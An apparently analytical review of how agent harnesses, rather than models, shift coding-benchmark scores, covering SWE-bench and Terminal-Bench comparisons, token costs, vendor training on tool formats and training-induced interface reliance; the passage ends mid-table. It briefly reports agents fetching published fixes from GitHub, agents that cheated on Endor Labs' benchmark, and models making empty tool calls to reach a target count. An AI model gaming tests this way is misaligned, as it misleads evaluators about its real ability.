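Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the model does when the models are of similar ability. They cite the research institute Epoch AI, which reported that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues from real code repositories. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has resolved the issue.

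Public leaderboards show similar gaps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose only tool is a command shell, and 49.6% with Codex CLI. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found a gap of 19.4 points between the best and worst harness for one model, compared with 22.8 points between Claude models in a single harness.

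Zhang and colleagues also ran their own tests of GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks under three harnesses, with two runs each and limits of 50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step. The minimal harness could not compress the history, retry failed calls or check its output, and the fullest could do all three. Switching from the minimal harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness shifted them by 2.5 to 5 points.

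The gain from the fuller harness measures how much retries and checks help, so it isn't evidence of structural reliance. The differences between models are small partly because the researchers picked three that were close together on a leaderboard.

### Comparisons of complete harnesses

Other studies compare harnesses that people already use. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi on a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose on command-line tasks.

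Two benchmarks each tested seven harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) had general-purpose harnesses resolve issues in eight groups of programming languages. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used office and technical tasks, with software engineering as one of six categories, and gave partial credit.

The last column shows the smallest and largest gap between the best and worst harness for any one model. Liu and Han's gaps are calculated from their published pass rates.

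| Study | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per pairing | Limits | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, hardest tasks | 7 | 3 | 45 | 1–3 | Same step cap, different time limits | 4–14 |
| Liu and Han, other tasks | 4 | 3 | 445 (391 for one model) | 1–2 | As above | 2–9 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 642 | 1 | 50 minutes, context of 1 million tokens | 1–7.5 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 15 minutes, 40 turns in two harnesses | 2–8 |
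| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 350 | 3 | 1 hour, 300 turns where supported | 10–24 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274 | 1 | 150 turns, context of 200,000 tokens | 5–39 |

These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different numbers of harnesses, tasks and runs.

To measure run-to-run noise, Liu and Han reran unchanged agents. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, as did swapping the harness, while swapping the model changed 26%. The harnesses' average scores over the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

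The evidence for single models is less precise. On the larger set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons. Results from a single run can also be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which was statistically significant for that run alone. Across both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

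Dan and colleagues found similarly small differences for two of their three models. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Of the six differences between pairs of harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode was significant. Six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap amounts to 11 tasks, and a technical fault may explain three of them. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grader used. The mismatch crashed the grader on five of Kimi K3's runs with Pi and two with OpenCode.

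Inkling's scores dropped by 5.8 and 7.5 points with Pi, which is too large a difference to be chance. Some harness effects may not show up in the other two models' scores, because both models solved nearly every task and their scores had little room to vary. Dan and colleagues also gave an agent a second attempt if it ran out of time without passing, which would help slow harnesses most.

The steady scores suggest that many recent models don't depend on one particular set of coding tools. OpenCode and Pi have tools for reading, searching and editing files that mini-SWE-agent lacks, but an agent can fall back on the shell here too. When Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of its usual result. The same was true when they removed the file-editing tools. With so few tasks, these tests could have missed a loss of several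 points.

### Pairings that go wrong

The largest gaps usually come from one particular pairing of model and harness. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. Every other model scored within 7 points of its best harness when run with Goose, so a generally weak harness doesn't explain the gap. Structural reliance would produce this pattern, but so would an incompatibility in how Goose handles Qwen's tool calls. Yao and colleagues found that some of Qwen's runs stopped making progress even after the model had corrected a faulty tool call.

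The same Qwen model also scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses on Liu and Han's larger set. A likely explanation is a setting that limits the length of each response. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. The limit ended 34 of OpenCode's trials, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han reran 73 affected tasks twice with a smaller limit and twice with a larger one. Qwen succeeded in 86 of 146 trials with the smaller limit and 99 with the larger, a difference that fits this explanation but is not statistically significant.

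DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash showed the opposite pattern. On the 45 hard tasks, it scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent over two runs, but the difference was less than 2 points on the larger set. A developer who tested only one of these models could conclude that OpenCode was clearly the best or worst harness, depending on which model they chose.

### Why the estimates disagree

Leaderboard entries come from different teams with different budgets, so they rarely differ only in the harness. Vats and Golev cite two Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries for Claude Opus 4.5 that scored 52.1% and 57.8%. The lower-scoring entry used about 65 times as many input tokens. Internet access can also differ. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the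 agents' access to everything except the model.

A poor connection between harness and benchmark can greatly lower a coding agent's score. In Claw-SWE-Bench, GLM 5.1 resolved only 19.3% of issues when the OpenClaw harness required it to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists every edited line. The benchmark could not apply 69.1% of those patches, often because of wrong line numbers or missing context. The model resolved 71.2% when it edited the files directly and the benchmark extracted the changes. Most of the 52-point difference is due to the awkward output format.

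The choice of harnesses matters too. GenericAgent, a very economical harness, came last with all three models in Claw-SWE-Bench. Leaving it out, along with a version that the researchers had optimised on the test tasks themselves, shrinks the gaps considerably:

| Model | Gap across seven harnesses (points) | Gap across the other five |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 24.3 | 10.3 |
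| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.2 | 5.6 |

Time limits could also lower some harnesses' scores, but the evidence for this is weak. Dan and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with its default limit of 30 seconds per command, while OpenCode and Pi had no limit. Many test suites take longer than 30 seconds, and in this study running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success. Yet mini-SWE-agent's scores were not significantly below OpenCode's for any model, perhaps because agents ran long commands in the background. Liu and Han initially stopped some of OpenCode's runs after 96 minutes but allowed Claude Code up to ten hours. When they gave OpenCode the longer limit, its timeouts disappeared and its score changed by one task.

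The same step limit can allow different amounts of work in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max averaged 72 tool calls in 37 steps with OpenCode, and 42 calls in 44 steps with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. A tight step limit would therefore let the model do less work with mini-SWE-agent.

### Older and newer models

Epoch AI's figures are for models from 2025, and the benefit of a fuller harness on bug-fixing tasks has tended to shrink since then. Hu and colleagues report that the OpenHands harness scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. They then ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with limits of 250 steps and six hours. The OpenCode harness's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with Qwen3-Max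 to 2.7 points with Qwen3.7-Max.

The trend isn't uniform. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the oldest one little and the middle ones more, but it led by only 0.6 points with the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't use a complex harness and that strong models often don't need one.

On larger tasks, strong models still gain a lot from a better harness. ProgramBench asks agents to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 on its 200 tasks with mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 with OpenCode and 52.3 with Claude Code. Adding file tools to mini-SWE-agent raised the score by 4.6 points, and subagents designed for this benchmark raised it by 5.9. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9, perhaps because the agent lost details it needed later.

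Hu and colleagues suggest that a fuller harness may matter less for bug fixing because developers have trained recent models heavily on such tasks. If so, small score differences between harnesses on SWE-bench and similar benchmarks could lead people to underestimate how much the harness matters for other coding work.

### A 10-point gap that explains 1% of the variance

Dan and colleagues attributed 32% of the variance in outcomes to differences between tasks, 2.7% to the model and only 0.3% to the harness. As the earlier worked example showed, a share that small is compatible with a 10-point gap in scores. A smaller case, in which an agent attempts ten tasks with each of two harnesses, shows the arithmetic:

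| Tasks | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 easy tasks | Solves all | Solves all |
| 4 very hard tasks | Solves none | Solves none |
| 1 other task | Solves it | Fails |
| Score | 60% | 50% |

The agent succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts, so the total variance is $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. Each harness's score lies 0.05 from the mean, so the harness variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, or 1% of the total. Differences between tasks account for 90%, and the one task that the agent solves only with harness A accounts for the remaining 9%.

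If every task were equally difficult, and an attempt had a 60% chance of success under harness A and 50% under harness B, the harness would still explain only 1% of the variance in the outcomes of single attempts. Luck would explain the rest. But the harness would explain all of the variance in the tasks' underlying success rates. A variance share therefore means little unless the researcher says whether it concerns single attempts, success rates or average scores.

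Dan and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so the 65% residual in their data combines luck with any tendency of a harness to help on some tasks and hurt on others. The 0.3% figure covers only average scores, so harnesses could still have larger effects on particular tasks.

Zhang and colleagues compared the variances of average scores, which leaves out differences between tasks. In their experiment, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Applying their formula to Dan and colleagues' scores reverses the result, with about 4.6 times as much variance between models as between harnesses. Most of the variance between models comes from Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability. With GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 alone, the two variances are similar and small enough to be noise.

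The ratio of 7.8 is fragile for the same reason. Liu and Han cite earlier research in which reruns on SWE-bench Verified had standard deviations above 1.5 points. On 100 tasks, an average of two runs would then have a standard deviation of at least 2.4 points, and three such averages would typically span 4 points by chance. The models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment differed by 2.5 to 5 points, so the ratio divides a real harness effect by model differences close to what chance alone would produce.

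### What changes when accuracy does not

Changing the harness often affects the tokens or money used per solved task much more than it affects the score. In Dan and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with each of the three harnesses. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task with Claude Code and 1.36 with OpenCode, without a detectable difference in score. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the most expensive harness cost 14% more per solved task than the cheapest.

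Three quantities explain most of this. The harness sends a preamble of $P$ tokens, mainly the system prompt and tool definitions, with every call. Each step adds about $h$ tokens to the history, and the agent takes $T$ steps. If the harness never shortens the history, the total input is roughly

$$TP + h\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Claude Code's preamble has 16,600 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's has 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code averaged 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent averaged 141. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the context, Claude Code would use about 7.1 million input tokens and mini-SWE-agent about 10 million. In Liu and Han's runs with this model, too, the harness with the smallest preamble used the most tokens.

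The preamble matters more on short jobs. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested seven harnesses and five models on one six-step job: find an issue in an online repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, request a merge and count some files. They ran most configurations once and checked the repository to see whether the agent had finished, which it had in 40 of 46 runs. When agents had only command-line tools, the median completed run used 14,660 input tokens with Pi and 410,797 with Claude Code, 28 times as many. The Claude Code figure comes from only two runs.

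The researchers also compared these command-line tools with a set of 44 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. In 13 comparisons with the same model and harness, the protocol's tools used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line tools, with a median of 0.93, so neither kind consistently used more. How the harness presents the tools may matter more. Four harnesses sent all 44 tool descriptions with every request, while a fifth sent seven and let the model look up the rest. The fifth used about a third as many tokens as the others, but it also differed from them in other ways.

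Vats and Golev report an even larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Much of the gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev acknowledge as a possible factor. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few if every turn resends the instructions, tool definitions and history.

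Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. In Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had its highest success rate with Hermes Agent, solving 81.7% of the 350 tasks for $36. It solved 76.1% with ZeroClaw for $99 and 71.5% with GenericAgent for $12. Extra steps could be a sign that an agent relies on a particular harness, if it needs them to work around unfamiliar tools before it succeeds. Total cost alone can't show this, because a long preamble raises it even when the agent does the same work.

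## Do the gaps show that coding models were trained on their maker's own harness?

The gaps alone are very weak evidence that a model was trained on its maker's harness. A model may score higher in that harness because it was trained on it, but the harness may also help every model, or its developers may have adjusted it to suit the model after training. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they trained models on particular tool formats, and these statements are better evidence than any difference in scores.

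### The native-advantage contrast

Suppose companies A and B each trained a model in their own harness. If that training matters, A's model should gain more from A's harness than B's model does. The *native-advantage contrast* is the difference between the two gains:

$$N = (S_{A,a} - S_{A,b}) - (S_{B,a} - S_{B,b}),$$

where $S_{A,a}$ is the score of A's model in A's harness, $S_{A,b}$ is its score in B's harness, and so on. Here is an example with invented scores:

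| | A's harness | B's harness | Gain from A's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| B's model | 66 | 64 | 2 |

The contrast is 8 − 2 = 6 points. Let $q$ be the number of points by which A's harness is better for models in general, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the extra points that each model gets in its own maker's harness. Then

$$S_{A,a} - S_{A,b} = q + f_A, \qquad S_{B,a} - S_{B,b} = q - f_B, \qquad N = f_A + f_B.$$

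The general quality of the harness cancels out. So does each model's ability, because the formula compares each model only with itself. But the contrast gives only the sum of the two advantages. If the sum is 6 points, A's model might have an advantage of 6 and B's none (with $q = 2$), or each might have 3 (with $q = 5$).

A researcher who tests only A's model and sees a gain of 8 points can't tell how much of it is $q$. If B's model also gained 8 points from A's harness, the contrast would be zero.

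Large gaps also occur when neither harness comes from the model's maker. Zhang and colleagues cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. When the harness changed from SWE-Agent to HAL Generalist, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, but with so few tasks, the difference between their drops has a standard error of about 13 points.

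The same scores show a weakness of the formula. GPT-5 and Claude lost the same number of points, but GPT-5's odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell by a factor of 6.2 and Claude's by a factor of 4.1. A harness that multiplied every model's odds by 1.5 would raise one model from 50% to 60% but another only from 90% to 93%. That would produce a contrast of 7 points without any training effect, so the models being compared should be about equally strong.

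### What the makers say about training

The clearest statements concern the tool for editing files. Suppose an agent has to change a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. It could express the edit in two ways:

| Format | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Patch | The old line marked with a minus, `-timeout = 30`, and the new one marked with a plus, `+timeout = 60` |
| String replacement | The text to find, `timeout = 30`, and the text to put in its place, `timeout = 60` |

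Both make the same change to the file, and a program could translate many such edits from one format to the other.

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* strongly recommends the exact OpenAI version of the patch tool `apply_patch` because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". The guide also recommends OpenAI's own tools for terminal commands and plans. It says the model can reliably call dedicated tools for reading files, while other custom tools can work but need more tuning.

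According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, developers who use the tool through OpenAI's API don't supply an input schema, because the model can already write the call. This suggests that the model learned the format in training, unless OpenAI's servers add a description that developers don't see. For an earlier model, GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) advised developers to provide only a terminal and `apply_patch`, with a short prompt based on the one in Codex CLI.

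Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI employee, describes training that covers more than the tool format. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness". Chua says the models learn to use tools, execution loops and compaction during this training, and that OpenAI in turn shapes the harness around how the model plans and recovers from failure.

Anthropic publishes schemas for five tools, including a shell and a text editor, and calls them "trained-in". It says it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs that used these exact tool signatures, and gives this as the reason to prefer them over equivalent tools that developers write themselves.

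Both companies benefit when developers adopt their tools, but only they know what their training contained. Their statements are good evidence that certain formats were in the training data. They do not show how much worse a model performs without those formats, or how many other formats it was trained on.

### What other companies change for each model

Companies that run many makers' models in one product have looked for such losses. One is Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, write that Cursor's harness gives OpenAI's models a patch tool and Anthropic's models a string-replacement tool. They say either maker's models can use either format, but use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. They don't publish the size of either effect.

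Cursor also spends weeks adjusting its harness to each new model before release. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Cursor (2025) made its tool names more like shell commands, because the Codex models had learned in training to search, read and edit through the shell. The company removed instructions about talking to the user during a task, which improved the final code. It also had to tell the model when to call a tool that checks code for errors, because the tool's definition alone was not enough.

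Some of these adjustments have little to do with familiarity. In Cursor's tests, removing GPT-5-Codex's earlier reasoning from the prompt lowered its performance by 30%. Cursor compares this with the 3% loss OpenAI reported for GPT-5 on a different benchmark. The difference between the two models may reflect familiarity, but an agent without its earlier reasoning also loses information and has to work out its plan again.

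Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, found similar preferences across seven families of models. They built a harness called Simple Strands Agent (SSA) and made small changes to it for each family:

| Models | What worked better |
|---|---|
| GPT | Editing with `apply_patch` |
| Grok 4.20 | Separate tools for viewing and editing, and files shown without line numbers |
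| Claude | A numerical target in the prompt, such as making at least 50 tool calls |
| Gemini and Grok | General advice to use tools as much as possible |

When given a target number of tool calls, Gemini and Grok often made empty calls until they reached it. Gupta and colleagues call the tool preferences a by-product of training. That explanation fits OpenAI's statements about `apply_patch`, but the researchers compared finished models and did not vary the training. Grok's trouble with line numbers, for example, could instead come from a general weakness in reading numbered text.

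A preference for a format doesn't necessarily affect the final score much. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well in Claude Code without the file-editing tools as with them, but it could still edit files through the shell, which Anthropic says it also trained the model to use.

### Cases where the maker's harness did better

The two scores that best fit the training explanation come from SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues took both figures from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Scale AI runs the standard harness and, according to Morph, uses the same set-up for every model.

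The gain of 9.5 points is large, given that the six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. But it comes from a single model, so it measures $q + f_A$. Calculating the contrast would require running a rival model of similar strength in both harnesses. If the rival also gained 9.5 points in Claude Code, the result would show only that Claude Code is the better harness.

The benchmark may also have affected the comparison. Gupta and colleagues found that its public containers included later versions of the code's history, which inflated some models' scores by up to 6.9%. If only one of the two Opus runs could read that history, that would explain some of the gap.

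Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case from xAI. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. As described earlier, GPT-5 likewise scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in OpenAI's Codex CLI than in mini-SWE-agent. Each comparison involves only one model, and mini-SWE-agent is so plain that most fuller harnesses might beat it.

A much larger gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

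Astra may have trained with these features. But better context management can also help a model that never trained with it, for example by keeping in the prompt a rule that the model found 200 steps earlier. The 37-point gap doesn't separate these two effects. Comparing Astra with a rival that keeps its history equally well would be fairer than comparing it with a rival in the Standard harness.

### Cases where it did not

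GitHub published a broader comparison in 2026. It ran two Claude models and two GPT models on five benchmarks, using both its own Copilot CLI and the harness from each model's maker (Claude Code for Claude, Codex CLI for GPT). The maker's harness did better in 6 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark, and Copilot CLI did better in at least 9. GitHub describes the results as parity because it considers the differences no larger than the variation between runs.

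GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in showing that customers lose nothing by leaving the maker's harness. It made the conditions fairly equal by using the same context size, reasoning effort and two-hour time limit. But two of its choices make the claim of parity less certain.

On benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, GitHub ran each configuration five times and reported the best run, which favours whichever harness has more variable scores. If one harness had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs and the other 2, reporting the best run would favour the first by about 2 points. GitHub also points to overlapping regions of one standard deviation in a chart of its Terminal-Bench results. But with five runs of each, two averages that differ by 1.5 standard deviations are significantly different, even though their regions overlap.

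An even clearer result against the training explanation comes from Endor Labs, which sells code-security software. Its benchmark tests whether an agent's code works and whether it also avoids a known vulnerability. Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, reported these scores for working code:

| Model | Cursor | Maker's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.2 | 61.5 (Codex) |
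| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1 | 87.2 (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.5 did 26 points worse in the harness of the company that trained it. This would seem to rule out a native advantage, but a single gap can't do that either. Nobody reported a score for Opus 4.7 in Codex. If that score were $x$, the contrast between Codex and Cursor would be

$$N = (61.5 - 87.2) - (x - 91.1) = 65.4 - x.$$

If Opus scored below 65.4% in Codex, the contrast would be positive. GPT-5.5 would then have handled Codex better than Opus did, even though GPT-5.5 scored much lower there than in Cursor.

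Codex may have had a general problem with these tasks. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but at least one other combination solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which he takes as a sign of a limitation in the harness. The 30 tasks can't explain the whole gap, because 26 points on a set of nearly 200 tasks is more than 45 tasks. One failure was an ordinary programming mistake, in which the agent gave a file-opening function an argument it doesn't accept.

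Endor Labs later revised its scores after finding errors in its security scoring and agents that had cheated. In *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, Compagna (2026) gives revised scores for working code from five Claude models:

| Model | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
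| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.1 | 83.2 |

Four of the five models did better in Cursor, although the gaps for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are small enough to be due to chance. Cheating may account for some of Fable 5's gap. Endor Labs found 38 cases of it in Claude Code and 29 in Cursor, and the nine extra failures could account for up to about 5 points.

Sonnet 5 scored 20 points higher in Claude Code than in Cursor, mostly because of the time limit. In Cursor, it ran out of time in 65 of 200 first attempts, compared with 20 in Claude Code. On tasks it completed in both, it typically took 46 turns in Cursor and 32 in Claude Code, and its typical response time per turn was almost the same. An agent unused to its tools might well need more turns. But Anthropic presumably trained the other four models with its own tools too, and they didn't have this disadvantage in Cursor.

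According to Sacra's *Endor Labs prioritizes signal over coverage*, OpenAI and Cursor are both customers of Endor Labs, which therefore has commercial ties to both sides of the GPT-5.5 comparison. Its later results don't include the same model in two harnesses. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, with GPT-6 Astra in Codex just behind. Each ran in its maker's harness, so their high scores could come entirely from the models.

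Gupta and colleagues provide the widest test of a harness from another company. With their harness, SSA, they matched or beat the model makers' published scores in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark, and they beat Anthropic's score for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers work for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which publishes a toolkit for building agents. The published scores may not come from the harnesses the makers sell, so these results don't directly compare SSA with Claude Code or Codex CLI.

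Cursor and SSA are also poor examples of unfamiliar harnesses, because both give each model the editing format that the developers believe it learned in training. A model that depended completely on that format could do as well there as in its maker's harness. Good scores in Cursor or SSA show that a model doesn't need all of its maker's harness, but they don't show what would happen if the format changed too.

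### Other ways to produce the gaps

Better engineering can raise a score without any change to the model. Zhang and colleagues cite a case on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which developers raised an agent's score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing its prompt, adding software around the model and making the agent check its work. In another case, an automatic search for a better harness raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Both gains came after training had finished, and they are similar in size to the 9.5 points that Opus 4.5 gained in Claude Code.

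More time, context or retries can do the same, and all three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment gained from a fuller harness. A benefit that all models share is part of $q$, so it cancels out in the contrast.

Tuning the harness to one model after training is a harder problem because its effect doesn't cancel out. Suppose a developer finds that Claude works better with a target of 50 tool calls and writes this into the prompt, and Gemini then makes empty calls in the same harness. The contrast would be positive even if Claude had never seen such a prompt in training. Zhang and colleagues mention a real example from Terminal-Bench, where a harness that developers had tuned around one model gave a lower score with another.

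A positive contrast shows that a model and a harness suit each other, but not which one the developers adapted to the other. In Chua's account of Codex, OpenAI adapted both.

A contrast near zero is ambiguous too. B may have trained its model in A's harness, which is quite possible for Codex CLI because its code is public. Or both models may have learned to follow any clear tool description, in which case training in the maker's harness would not show up in the scores.

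### Tests that would separate the explanations

A better test would start with a copy of the maker's harness and change only the names and formats. Codex CLI suits this because anyone can modify it. A researcher could rename its shell tool, replace `apply_patch` with string replacement, and have a program translate the agent's edits back into patches. The retries, context management, time limits and advice in the prompt would stay the same. A second pair of harnesses would use the same two sets of names and formats without Codex's other features.

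Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival of similar strength got these scores, which are again invented:

| Harness | OpenAI's model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, original names and formats | 70 | 67 |
| Codex CLI, changed names and formats | 66 | 66 |
| Plain harness, Codex names and formats | 61 | 58 |
| Plain harness, changed names and formats | 57 | 57 |

OpenAI's model scores 13 points lower in the last row than in the first. Changing the names and formats lowers its score by 4 points in either harness, and removing Codex's other features lowers it by 9. The rival loses 1 point when the names and formats change, so the new ones may be slightly harder for any model. The best estimate of how much OpenAI's model depends on the familiar names and formats is therefore about 3 points.

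The copy's prompt has to use the new tool names everywhere, or the agent will receive contradictory instructions. Both versions also need a full written description of the editing tool. If only the new format came with an explanation, the model would have to rely on memory for the original. Researchers should also count rejected edits and reasoning tokens, because those are the drawbacks that Heule and Katz report.

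The best comparison for a coding model might be another model from the same company. GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained further for coding agents, so the two share much of their earlier training. If GPT-5-Codex's performance dropped more than GPT-5's when the format changed, the extra training would be the likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because that training also taught GPT-5-Codex more about coding in general.

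Researchers could also compare the editing formats from old and new versions of a harness, if the company changed the format between two generations of models. If familiarity matters, the older model should do best with the old format and the newer model with the new one. If the new format is just better, both models should do best with it. Researchers would have to put both formats into the same version of the harness to keep other improvements out of the comparison.

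Even a clear result from these tests would not show where the familiarity came from. OpenAI has published descriptions and examples of `apply_patch`, so a model could have learned the format from public text without being trained in Codex CLI. To isolate the effect of agent training, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model that differ only in the interfaces used during that training.

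## Does training on one interface cause the reliance?

Experiments that test the same model before and after training show that training on a single interface can cause reliance on it. After reinforcement learning, models usually improve much more under the familiar interface than under a changed one, but they seldom perform worse under the changed one than they did before training. Training by imitation harms performance under a changed interface more than reinforcement learning does.

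It helps to separate these two outcomes. For each interface $I$, let the gain from training be

$$G(I) = S_{\text{after}}(I) - S_{\text{before}}(I),$$

where $S$ is the model's score. If $I_0$ is the training interface and $I_1$ a changed one, training has increased reliance by $G(I_0) - G(I_1)$ points. It has done harm only if $G(I_1)$ is negative. A model that goes from 20 to 60 under the familiar interface and from 20 to 30 under the other has become more reliant by 30 points, even though both scores rose.

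### Household tasks with one tool schema

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, turned ALFWorld's text commands into tool calls. They trained agents with one schema and tested them with three:

| Schema | Tools | The same step |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0, used in training | 13 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| v1.1, renamed | 13 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
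| v2.0, renamed and merged | 5 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The system prompt always described the current schema, and the environment rejected calls that did not fit it.

The researchers also varied how much help the harness gave. The plain harness had a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also listed, at every step, the tools that would work in the current state. The rich one also explained when each tool works and how it helps complete a task, and showed what the agent was carrying.

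They used two reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, here eight, and compares the rewards. Attempt $i$, with reward $R^i$, gets the score

$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if this score is positive and less likely if it is negative. GiGPO adds a second comparison, between actions that different attempts took from the same state, so it can credit a good step in a failed attempt. In both cases, success earned a reward of 10 and each invalid action cost 0.1.

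These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B on 274 test tasks, in percent:

| Training | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Plain | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Plain | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
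| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
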